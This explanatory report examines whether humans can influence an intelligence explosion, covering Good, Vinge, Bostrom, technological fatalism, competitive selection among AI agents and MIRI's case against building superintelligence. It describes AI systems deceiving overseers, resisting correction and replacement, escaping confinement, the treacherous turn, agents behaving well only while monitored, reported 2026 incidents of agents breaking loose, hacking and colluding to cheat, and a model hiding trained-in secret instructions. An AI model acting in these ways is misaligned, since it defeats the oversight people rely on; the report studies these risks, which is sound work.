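# Can humans influence the outcome of an intelligence explosion?

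## What an intelligence explosion is and what influencing one would mean

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) to far beyond human ability. AI systems would drive it by doing the research that produces better AI systems, which would then do that research better and faster. Nobody has seen one happen, but *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 53% of machine-learning researchers thought one at least 50% likely. The survey defined an intelligence explosion as a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

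Whether people could change how an intelligence explosion ends, or would only live through it, depends partly on facts about AI and partly on how one defines influence.

### Good's argument and its proviso

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). If a machine could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity, it could also design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before 2000. He also thought that human survival depended on building it early.

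Good's machine is now usually called superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers restates the argument as a sequence of generations, each creating a more intelligent one. A book draft titled *Ethics and Superintelligence* sets out the formal version, in which there will be human-level AI, which will lead to AI above human level, and eventually to AI as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Chalmers qualifies the steps with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops a step from going through, and a human decision not to build the next system would be one. With this qualification, the argument does not show that an explosion must come whatever people do.

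Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat points out that people who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. Barrat takes it to mean that Good did not expect people to know how to control the machine, so the machine would have to tell them. This is somewhat circular, because the machine's advice on control would be worth having only if somebody had already made the machine cooperative. In the 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity*, the writer Vernor Vinge objected that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

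Six years before the famous paper, Good (1959) put the matter more bluntly to an IBM audience in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Once machines design better machines, Good said, the result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". People would thus choose the aim of the machines that determined the outcome. Much of the later dispute is over whether an aim that people choose at the beginning can still govern the outcome.

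Researchers now discuss Good's aim as alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its makers or users intend. A system can be very capable but badly aligned. It can also seem aligned in tests but behave differently in use, which is one reason nobody can simply give a system the right goals and confirm that it has them.

### Self-improvement in late 2026

Good imagined a single machine that passes a threshold of intelligence and then designs its successor. The process under way in 2026 is more gradual and is commonly called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that the leading companies disagree about what the term covers. Some apply it to any contribution by AI to the improvement of AI, others only to AI that does all the work alone. The broad sense is more useful for a question about human influence because it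 allows for the human share of the work to shrink gradually. In this report, RSI therefore means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, whether people do much, little or none of the work.

The "self" in "self-improvement" can mislead, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what it refers to. A developer (a company or state body that builds the most capable AI models) runs thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little help. The agents write code, run experiments and report results, but no single program rewrites itself. The findings that hold up go into the next training run, the long and expensive computation that produces a new model, and the new model powers better agents. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it (Hastings-Woodhouse puts the ratio at between 100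 and 1,000), so a developer that has trained one good AI researcher can run a great many copies.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that by May 2026 the company's model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that, by the company's own figures, Claude was also leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from none in February. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a brief instruction while people supervise. None of the work was fully autonomous. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that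 this help is already speeding up the company's progress.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has similarly automated some of its research, but unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents there complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, yet fail three quarters of the harder coding tasks about how a finished model runs. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

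One of Anthropic's experiments shows how small that human role can become. The company gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It also gave them a scale for scoring progress, from 0% for the performance of the weak supervisor alone to 100% for that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but did little else of consequence. The method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, so the result doesn't prove that agents can do safety research in general. But it suggests that "people set the goals" may soon mean that people make a few decisions and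 machines do a very large amount of work based on each one.

That can be read in two ways. Someone who makes only the few decisions that matter most may have more influence than someone who types all the code, or those decisions may be the last ones left before the systems take them over too. Favaro and Clark call full RSI, in which AI designs and builds its successor alone, "not inevitable", but they also think it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

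### Where people could act

People could influence an intelligence explosion by deciding whether and when to start it, what goals to give the AI systems, how fast to let it run, whether to interrupt it, and whether to give up the final say.

People still have some choice over whether an intelligence explosion starts. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that one becomes far more likely if companies decide to automate AI research, which they could decide not to do. OpenAI aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028, but says that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% (Lermen, 2026, *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*). A later start would help if people used the extra time to work on alignment and prepare governments.

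Good cared most about the choice of goals. This covers both the aims that training gives a model and the tasks that people assign to the agents, which can work on making models more capable or on making them safer. Pace is a separate choice. A developer can deliberately limit how fast capability rises without stopping, which is called pacing. One practical way to control pace is through the supply of computing power, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide theirs.

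Unlike the other choices, interruption may stop being possible. If a model turns out badly today, its developer can go back to an earlier model, retrain the faulty one or pause. Lermen argues that all of these options may be lost once a system is both misaligned and strongly superhuman, because it could mislead its overseers, resist correction and prevent its own replacement. A developer that plans to stop later may therefore be unable to do so.

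The final say is the power to overrule. People could keep it even when AI does nearly all the work, much as a board of directors can overrule a company's managers while barely following the daily business. People could also deliberately pass it to AI systems, which is a handover, or keep it in name but lose the ability to use it.

### What counts as meaningful influence

Meaningful influence over an intelligence explosion is the ability to change its outcome in a foreseeable direction and in a way that lasts. The definition needs these conditions because almost any action changes something about the future. The outcome here is the state of the world after the rapid phase: whether people are alive and free, who or what holds power, and what the most capable systems are trying to do.

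The test of difference compares what happens if somebody acts with what happens if they don't. Suppose one developer cancels a training run and a rival completes an equivalent run a month later. The cancellation changed which company is ahead and perhaps nothing else. Favaro and Clark similarly judge that a single company could pause immediately and that this would change the front-runner, but would accomplish much less than a pause by all companies. A pause by one company could still pass the test if the new front-runner builds something better or worse than the old one would have.

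An action passes the test of foreseeable direction if the person taking it had good reason beforehand to expect the kind of change they wanted, even if they were not certain of it.

Persistence is how well an influence lasts through later generations of models. A developer may train a model to be honest, but little of that honesty may be left five generations later, after models have done most of the work of developing one another. Faults could also persist. Favaro and Clark worry that the rare misalignment in present models might compound as the models build their successors. The extreme case is lock-in, in which particular values, rulers or institutions, good or bad, become very hard to change for a very long time.

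A power failure might delay a developer's training run by a week. In the meantime, the engineers fix different bugs and the data arrive in a different order, so the resulting model is slightly different. Its successors differ a little more, and eventually the delay may have changed many details of the world, some of them permanently. The delay passes the test of difference and perhaps that of persistence, but it fails the test of direction, because nobody could have predicted whether the changes would be for better or worse. If the chance of a good outcome was 40% before the power failure, 40% is still the best estimate after it. A week's delay would count more as influence if the developer had chosen it to finish a safety test that could expose a dangerous fault.

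Suppose a choice raises the chance of a good outcome from 40% to 45% and never spoils an outcome that would otherwise have been good. Out of a hundred worlds like this one, forty would have ended well anyway, and the choice makes five more end well. In the other ninety-five, it does not affect whether the outcome is good. The choice is still a meaningful influence if the gain was foreseeable and does not fade in later rounds. So people can have meaningful influence even if things would probably turn out the same either way. They lack it only if their choices do not change the odds, nobody can tell which way the odds change, or the change does not last.

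People who claim this kind of influence also face a difficulty, because there is only one world and nobody will be able to look back and check whether the five points were real. They have to defend the claim with reasons given in advance, and people easily overrate their own plans.

Influence can pass all three tests regardless of who has it or whether it does any good. A small group that used AI to seize power permanently would pass all of them. The head of a leading developer may have a great deal of meaningful influence while a voter in a country with no AI industry has practically none. "Humans can influence the outcome" would then be true, but of little comfort to most people. OpenAI writes that the decision on whether and how to proceed must rest on informed democratic choices, and Favaro and Clark want people outside the companies to take part. Both are statements of intent from organisations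 that currently make most of these decisions themselves. Influence also depends on whether people act together. The developers could jointly slow down tomorrow, but each may be right to think that slowing down alone would achieve little.

Views differ mainly because people disagree about how fast the process would run, whether anyone could check it, and whether competitors could hold back. Fatalists think technology and competition have already settled the outcome. Others think people have influence but lose it once the process starts. Some reply that earlier choices, especially about goals, will keep shaping what happens afterward. Believers in steering think people can still change the pace, direction or goals while AI systems are improving themselves. Another group expects slow institutions and markets to keep people in charge however fast the laboratories move. Some would choose to hand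 control to AI, while others fear that people will lose it gradually without ever deciding to give it up.

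## The view that technology and competition have already settled the outcome

On the fatalist view, nothing people decide will change how an intelligence explosion ends. Its modern defenders start from the observations that inventions tend to arrive in a certain order whoever makes them, and that groups that reject a powerful invention tend to lose to groups that adopt it. Almost nobody holds the view without qualification, so the strongest case for it combines arguments from writers who each defend part of it.

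### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is a family of claims that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits Karl Marx with starting the modern debate by remarking that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. The economist Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, split this remark into two questions: whether technologies must arrive in a fixed order, and whether a particular technology leads to a particular kind of society.

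Heilbroner thought that technologies appear in a roughly fixed order. His evidence was that people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that inventors work at a shared frontier of knowledge. Technologies also rarely appear far ahead of their time, and nobody tried to draw power from the atom in 1700. Finally, scientists can often predict in general terms what technology will be able to do in twenty-five or even fifty years. Heilbroner explained the order by arguing that a society cannot apply knowledge it lacks or make things its industries are too crude to make. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but it was an expensive toy. Many centuries later, James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit a piston to a cylinder, and steam power on an industrial scale was not possible until there was a metalworking industry. Heilbroner knew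 of no empirical studies of the question and did not regard any of this as proof.

Heilbroner was more guarded about whether technology determines society. A technology requires a certain kind of workforce. The hand-mill suited craftsmen who worked at home and set their own hours, while the steam-mill required operatives who came to the factory and kept to the machine's schedule. But the Soviet Union, which called itself socialist, had much the same machinery as the capitalist countries. Heilbroner was sure that a computerised society would have technicians and bureaucrats, but he could not say whether a capitalist or a commissar would be in charge of it. He called this position "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from William James. It supports fatalism less than it may seem to, because most people who ask how an intelligence explosion will end care much more about who will be in charge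 than about what kind of work people will do.

Heilbroner also thought that technological determinism was a problem of a particular period, when markets and science drove technical change but the institutions that might guide it were still rudimentary. He expected the problem to remain until there was far more public control over technology than in 1967. If he was right, the sense that machines make history comes partly from weak institutions, which people can strengthen.

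This doesn't explain what would force a society to take the next step in the sequence if it did not want to. In a 2015 paper on technological determinism, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism. States, companies and other groups differ in which technologies they adopt and how they organise themselves around them, and some of these choices bring wealth or military strength. Groups that decline a useful technology are conquered, go bankrupt or decide to copy the groups that adopted it. Eventually only adopters remain, whatever anyone originally wanted.

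Japan's rulers, for example, had kept foreign contact to a minimum for more than two centuries when American warships arrived in 1853. Just over fifty years later, the country had railways, factories and a navy that had defeated Russia's. Japan had not been conquered, but its leaders adopted the new technology because they expected to lose without it. Different leaders would probably have reached the same conclusion eventually.

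Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect the same to happen with AI, as institutions that keep people in their decisions give way to institutions that do not. The mechanism is powerful because it works even on well-informed people with good intentions, but it acts only on features that affect who wins, and it needs time. Dafoe thought that determinist claims and their opposites can both be true at different scales, because the effects of individual choices tend to disappear over centuries and across whole civilisations but are easy to see over a few years in a few organisations. An intelligence explosion might take a few years or less and involve a handful of developers, which is the scale at which determinism is usually least convincing.

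### The claim that the future of AI is already written

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize to automate all human work, apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have, "to a first approximation", already fixed the course of civilisation. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than the ship's captain people like to imagine, and say that barriers can delay the water but not keep it from the valley floor.

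Barnett and colleagues draw much of their evidence from simultaneous inventions. They quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who held that independent multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once need explaining. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

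If Hall had never been born, Héroult would still have given the world cheap aluminium in the same year. Barnett and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. On this reasoning, another company would soon have trained something similar if OpenAI had not existed.

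Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had had no contact for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, street grids around central plazas, currency, the concept of zero, a monarch, a nobility and officials who collected taxes. Octopuses and vertebrates likewise evolved camera-like eyes independently. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that anyone who keeps working on the problem will find it.

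Barnett and colleagues then argue that people cannot choose to have AI only as a tool. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still cleans one room at a time, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They think the same holds for nearly every job, so AI that replaces workers will beat AI that assists them, and a nation that refuses to replace workers with AI will soon fall far behind. People did hold back nuclear power and human cloning, but Barnett and colleagues don't think these are good counterexamples, because nuclear power has close substitutes and cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

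This is a strong case that work will be automated, but a weaker one for fatalism about an intelligence explosion. Barnett and colleagues argue that certain systems will exist, but they say little about what those systems will try to do.

### Selection among AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a reason to think that competition would shape the systems' behaviour too. Natural selection can happen outside biology wherever there is variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how well the variants survive and spread. Companies adapt AI agents to different jobs and give them different rules, developers copy the designs that worked, and the more useful agents end up with more copies and more responsibility.

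Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, and a less scrupulous rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have every legal option and some illegal ones, so they will rarely do worse and will sometimes do better. The rival grows, and the first company loses business or relaxes its rules. Competition can erode oversight in the same way. If an agent has written good advertisements for a year without needing correction, the people who check its work begin to seem unnecessary. A company that removes them saves money, which puts pressure on its competitors.

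Hendrycks calls the traits that win this contest selfish, in roughly the biologist's sense, because they spread the AI's influence at people's expense. An AI can be selfish in this sense without any ill will. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of AI systems that help people build more intelligent successors which happen to be harder to understand. These systems have behaved selfishly because people end up with less control, even if they gave exactly the help somebody asked for.

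Selection among animals is slow, but its effect depends on the number of generations rather than the number of years, and Hendrycks imagines several generations of AI passing in minutes. This partly answers the point about scale, because a process that looks short to people could include more than enough generations for selection to take effect. Hendrycks also warns that it would not be enough for careful developers to build AI that cares about people, because others will build AI that cares less and outcompetes it. This is the closest Hendrycks comes to fatalism, since a good choice would make no lasting difference.

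Hendrycks still thinks people could counteract selection. He proposes designing the agents' motivations more carefully, limiting what the agents may do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

### Ball's "silent consensus"

It is hard to know how many people in the AI industry are fatalists. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI policy, believes that a version of the view is widespread in the industry. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), published in November, is adapted from a lecture Ball gave at Harvard the month before. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball told the audience that the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI surpasses human intelligence and increasingly runs companies and governments. Ball said that people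 in the industry don't agree that this would be good, but "share the intuition that it is inevitable".

Ball describes the silent consensus in order to reject it, and told the lecture audience, "I detest the sense of inevitability". Ball's main argument is that if believers in the consensus had heard a description of today's AI five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment and a much greater loss of human power than have occurred. This is evidence against the speed of change they expect. It is weaker evidence against the outcome they expect, since people could also lose their jobs and power slowly.

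Ball also acknowledged that this rejection could prove wrong, and that if companies run entirely by AI begin to outcompete companies run by people, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned. That would be Dafoe's mechanism operating among firms. Ball and the fatalists therefore agree to a surprising extent about what would follow if fully automated companies won, but disagree about whether they will.

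Ball's account is one insider's impression, and a shared intuition that something is inevitable is poor evidence that it is. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes the popularity of such predictions to the lecture fees and book contracts they bring forecasters, and to the comfort audiences take in believing that somebody has already written the future. Barnett and colleagues also have an interest in promoting this view, as their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join the company and help accelerate the inevitable. None of this shows that the predictions are false.

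### The argument step by step

Put together, these pieces make the following argument:

1. Someone will build AI that can improve itself far beyond human ability.
2. Whoever builds it will face the same competitive pressures.
3. Those pressures will fix what the AI is like.
4. So no choice that people make now matters to the outcome.

The claim that someone will build it has the most historical support, and simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. But historians of invention mostly study things that were invented. They have no complete list of inventions that were possible but went unused, so the record makes invention look more automatic than it is. Heilbroner gives the example of interchangeable parts, which manufacturers introduced in France and then independently in England. The system didn't catch on in either country, because governments took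 little interest and markets gave little encouragement. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. In Mexico, craftsmen put wheels on small clay figures long before Cortés arrived, but archaeologists have found no wheeled carts from that time, probably because there were no animals to pull them. Whether people adopt an invention depends on demand and institutions as well as technical feasibility. These cases weaken the claim but don't refute it, because demand for AI is enormous.

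An intelligence explosion would also be a process rather than a single invention. Hall discovered how to smelt aluminium while working at home, but an organisation would run an intelligence explosion on a vast amount of computing power, at some speed and under some degree of supervision. Even if ten developers would all eventually discover how to automate AI research, they would not necessarily all run it at full speed, or with the same goals and checks.

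The claim that developers face equal pressures is only loosely true. A developer with a two-year lead can spend a month on safety tests and stay well ahead, while one with a two-week lead would fall behind. A state laboratory answers to different people than a listed company does. The pressure on any one developer also comes largely from what other developers do and what the law allows, both of which people decide. It is hard to know whether competitors could agree to ease this pressure, but that doesn't make it inevitable. Hendrycks describes, as highly improbable, a case in which a trustworthy laboratory discovers the key algorithm first and sells it so cheaply that nobody bothers to develop another. There would then be few competing developers for selection to act on. The fatalist argument therefore depends on there being many serious competitors, and policy partly determines how many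 there are.

A more basic problem with the claim that competition determines what the AI is like is that competition removes designs that lose but does not choose between designs that do equally well. According to MIT Technology Review, household refrigerators could have burned natural gas, but they run on electric motors because the electric power industry influenced consumers' choices decades ago. Refrigerators were probably coming anyway, but how they work depended on who had influence at the time. Similarly, Bell and Gray arrived at nearly the same telephone on the same day, but for much of the twentieth century a private company ran most of the American network while state post offices ran many of the European ones.

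If an AI system's goals are like the refrigerator's motor, and systems with quite different goals could compete equally well, developers have real freedom in choosing the goals. Hendrycks would reply that goals are different, because an agent with fewer scruples always has more options. But the extra options help only if they bring a net gain. Suppose an agent could gain $100,000 by fraud, with a 10% chance of being caught and fined $500,000. The expected fine is $50,000, so fraud earns $50,000 on average and the honest agent is at a disadvantage. If better monitoring raises the chance of detection to 40%, the expected fine is $200,000, and fraud loses $100,000 on average. People can therefore change which traits give an advantage by improving monitoring, without changing the agents themselves.

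This does not resolve Hendrycks's worry. A ruthless agent that can make the same calculation will behave well while it expects to be caught, so the fine removes the reward for ruthlessness but may not make the agent any less ruthless. Monitoring would also have to keep up with systems that become better at hiding what they do. The argument that competition determines the character of AI is therefore much weaker when people can check the systems' behaviour than when nobody can.

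Even if competition does fix the character of the most capable AI, it does not follow that no choice matters. Other features of the transition would still matter, including when it happens, who is ahead at the time, what protections people have, and what happens to them on the way. Barnett and colleagues plainly think that timing matters, because they want to hasten automation, which could bring medical cures that extend the lives of billions of people now alive. But automation that arrives ten years earlier could also cause deaths if it arrives before anyone knows how to align the systems.

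The atomic bomb shows how much it can matter when a technology arrives and who gets it first. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested the first bomb in July 1945, about two months after Germany surrendered. Even if somebody was always going to build the bomb, it mattered a great deal that Germany did not build it first. Barnett and colleagues' comparison of the Aztecs with the Spanish illustrates the same point. To a first approximation, the two civilisations had arrived at many of the same inventions, but the Spanish also had steel, horses and a disease to which the Aztecs had no immunity, and by 1521 the Aztec empire had fallen.

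A fatalist can fall back on the weaker claim that technology and competition push hard toward certain outcomes and that most individual choices change little. This claim is quite plausible and close to Heilbroner's soft determinism, but it allows that some choices could still meaningfully change the odds.

### The Idle Argument

Some people reach fatalism more directly, by reasoning that if the future is already settled, effort must be useless. Ancient philosophers called this the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would have no reason to do anything. Cicero records it in *On Fate*, using the example of an illness. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, calling a doctor won't change that. One or the other is fated, so according to the argument, there is no point in calling a doctor.

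The best-known reply comes from Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC. He believed that fate governs everything, but argued that some events are fated only together with others. If the wrestler Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he must also be fated to have an opponent, because nobody can wrestle alone. In the same way, a patient may be fated to recover by calling a doctor, in which case the call is fated too and helps bring about the recovery.

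The Idle Argument confuses "you will recover" with "you would recover even if you did not call a doctor." The second statement may be false even when the first is true. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI. An intelligence explosion may end well because people worked on alignment, so even if we knew it would end well, we could not conclude that it would do so without that work.

Chrysippus's reply doesn't prove that effort works, since some illnesses would be incurable even in a world without fate. If Dafoe's mechanism is right, refusing a useful technology is often like treating an incurable illness, because competition brings a society to the same place in the end. Answering that argument requires examining how competition works. Chrysippus shows only that nobody can skip this work by pointing out that the future is already settled.

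### Determinism, inevitability and powerlessness

Fatalism owes some of its appeal to a confusion between determinism, inevitability and one person's lack of power.

Determinism is the thesis that earlier causes fix everything that happens. People's decisions are among those causes, so determinism alone doesn't mean that people have no influence. A chess program's moves may follow entirely from its code and its opponent's moves, but they still affect whether it wins.

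An outcome is inevitable if it would come about whatever people chose to do. People could not influence such an outcome, but they might still influence others, so much depends on how the outcome is described. It could be inevitable that machines will eventually do most work, for example, but still undecided whether people will be able to vote out their governments. *human agency at stake*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency. Fatalists often establish that a broadly described outcome is inevitable, such as the arrival of very capable AI, and then assume the same of a narrower one, such as what that AI will do to people.

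Even if no single person or organisation can change the outcome of an intelligence explosion, that does not make the outcome inevitable, because many people acting together may be able to change it.

Suppose there are five developers, and an intelligence explosion has a 60% chance of ending well if all five hold back and a 40% chance if even one does not. Together they can raise the chance by twenty percentage points, but one developer's restraint only helps if the other four also hold back. If each of those four independently has a 50% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is one in sixteen, and the fifth developer's restraint adds only 1.25 points. If each has a 90% chance, the chance that all four do is about 66%, and the fifth's restraint adds about thirteen points. So a developer who becomes convinced that the others will never hold back has much less reason to hold back,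 and once the others notice this, they also have much less reason to.

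## The view that human influence ends once the process starts

Some people think that humans can choose whether to start an intelligence explosion but can't influence it once it is under way. Fatalists agree that nobody could steer the process, but they think it is bound to begin.

### Vinge's avalanche

Vernor Vinge gave an early version of this view in his 1993 essay, *The coming technological singularity*. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and expected it to bring "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". The runaway might surprise even the researchers who set it off, who could think they were only adjusting a few settings. The human era would be over a month or two later, or perhaps a day or two later.

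The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining such machines and examining their results before anyone used them. Vinge thought this would fail. He compared the machine to a person shut in a house by guards who think a million times more slowly. If the guards spent an hour considering the prisoner's advice, the prisoner would have over a century to plan what to say next. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with advice that would also lead to escape. He did not trust built-in rules either, because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, and competitors would build machines without them.

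Vinge did not think anyone could prevent the process from starting, because a country that banned the technology would only ensure that another got it first. But he called people "the initiators" and wrote that they can still choose some of the initial conditions, since even the largest avalanche begins with something small. He admitted that it may not be clear which push would help. If nobody can predict what a push will do, it does not give people meaningful influence over the outcome.

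### Bostrom on takeoff and the treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out in much more detail how people could lose control. He calls the period from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

In Bostrom's model, the rate of improvement is the effort put into improving the system divided by the difficulty of improving it. When the system itself supplies most of the effort, the effort grows with the system's ability. If the difficulty stays constant, the ability *I* then grows at a rate proportional to itself, *dI/dt = kI*, so it doubles at regular intervals. If the difficulty rises in proportion to ability, ability grows only linearly. Self-improvement therefore produces a fast takeoff only if further improvements don't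 become hard too quickly.

The speed of takeoff affects who ends up with power. A six-month lead over the nearest rival is small in a thirty-year takeoff, but in a one-week takeoff the leading project would finish before the rival had started. It could then have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, including governments. Either the people running the project or the AI itself might hold this advantage.

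People might not notice the danger in time because of what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to get away with behaving badly. An AI with bad goals that understands its situation has a reason to cooperate while people can still retrain it or switch it off. Bostrom imagines years in which vehicles and robots have fewer accidents as they get smarter, so everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. That conclusion is true of systems too weak to gain anything by treachery, but it may be false of the first one strong enough to succeed.

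### The case against starting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, popularized the view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay written independently of the book, makes much the same case. Its main premises are that AI systems will have goals nobody chose, that they will overcome human resistance, and that people will be unable to undo the first serious failure.

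The premise about goals comes from how developers make AI. A training algorithm adjusts a very large network of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well. Nobody writes the system's goals into it, and developers can't yet read the resulting network. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Training might similarly produce goals that fit the developers' wishes only in conditions like those of training.

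To show why people would be outmatched, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people, doing about two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI regards this as a minimum, since a superintelligence could also think better. It could threaten people without hating them, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, and people both use resources and interfere.

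The premise about failure is that engineers usually learn from their mistakes, but can't if a mistake kills them or leaves them powerless. No matter how many tests a system has passed, its developers won't know whether they can trust it with a real chance to take over until it has one. MIRI calls this the "first critical try".

If all of this is right, people can't influence the outcome once the process starts, because they can't give the system the right goals, defeat it, or correct it afterwards. The remaining choice is not to build it. MIRI wants a worldwide halt until there is scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not act aggressively.

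Yudkowsky has sometimes sounded like a fatalist. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls Yudkowsky's post of April Fool's Day 2022 announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" because humanity was not going to solve alignment. But the title of his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional, and they would have little reason to campaign for a halt if they thought one was impossible. Vinge thought that people could not prevent an intelligence explosion from starting but might choose good initial conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares think roughly the opposite, that people can prevent the start but cannot choose good initial conditions. A fatalist believes that people can do neither.

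*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes several events from the year after the book came out that fit the book's case. By March 2026, Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation-state. In May, AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI and reached the internet, and in July they hacked other companies. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August the public learned that the incidents were much worse than it had first suggested.

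These events support the premise about goals, since nobody at OpenAI meant to build agents that would do this. They also suggest that a developer may be slow to notice or admit that it has lost control of something. But people could still investigate afterwards and change what they did next, so these failures were not irreversible. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that people can recover from every failure before the last one.

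If the argument needs all three premises, each must be about 97% likely, given the ones before it, to support a forecast above 90%. If each is 80% likely, the chance that all three hold is about 51%, and at 70% each, it is about 34%. The case for not starting depends much less on these numbers than the forecast does, because a one-in-three chance of extinction would also be a very strong reason not to start.

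### Whether good behaviour is evidence of good goals

A natural objection to the premise about goals is that current systems mostly behave well. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what a typical human would, though he considers the choice close. But he remains very worried about future systems.

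*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay by Mechanize's founders about the book, makes a more hostile objection. It argues that if bad behaviour shows that AI is dangerous, and good behaviour shows only that it is biding its time, then no observation could count against the theory.

Good behaviour is weaker evidence that a system is trustworthy if a badly aligned system could fake it well. Suppose you think a system is equally likely to be trustworthy or treacherous, and that a trustworthy one would pass a set of tests 99% of the time. If a treacherous one would pass 90% of the time, a pass raises your confidence that the system is trustworthy from 50% to only about 52%. If a treacherous one is worse at faking and would pass 40% of the time, a pass raises it to about 71%. So if the theory of the treacherous turn is right, some weaker systems should try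 to deceive their testers and get caught.

MIRI cites experiments in which Anthropic researchers trained a model with secret instructions. The model didn't reveal them during tests, and it calculated, though incompetently, when to lie to its evaluators. This shows that a model can hide a goal it was given, but it is weaker evidence that models will acquire such goals by themselves.

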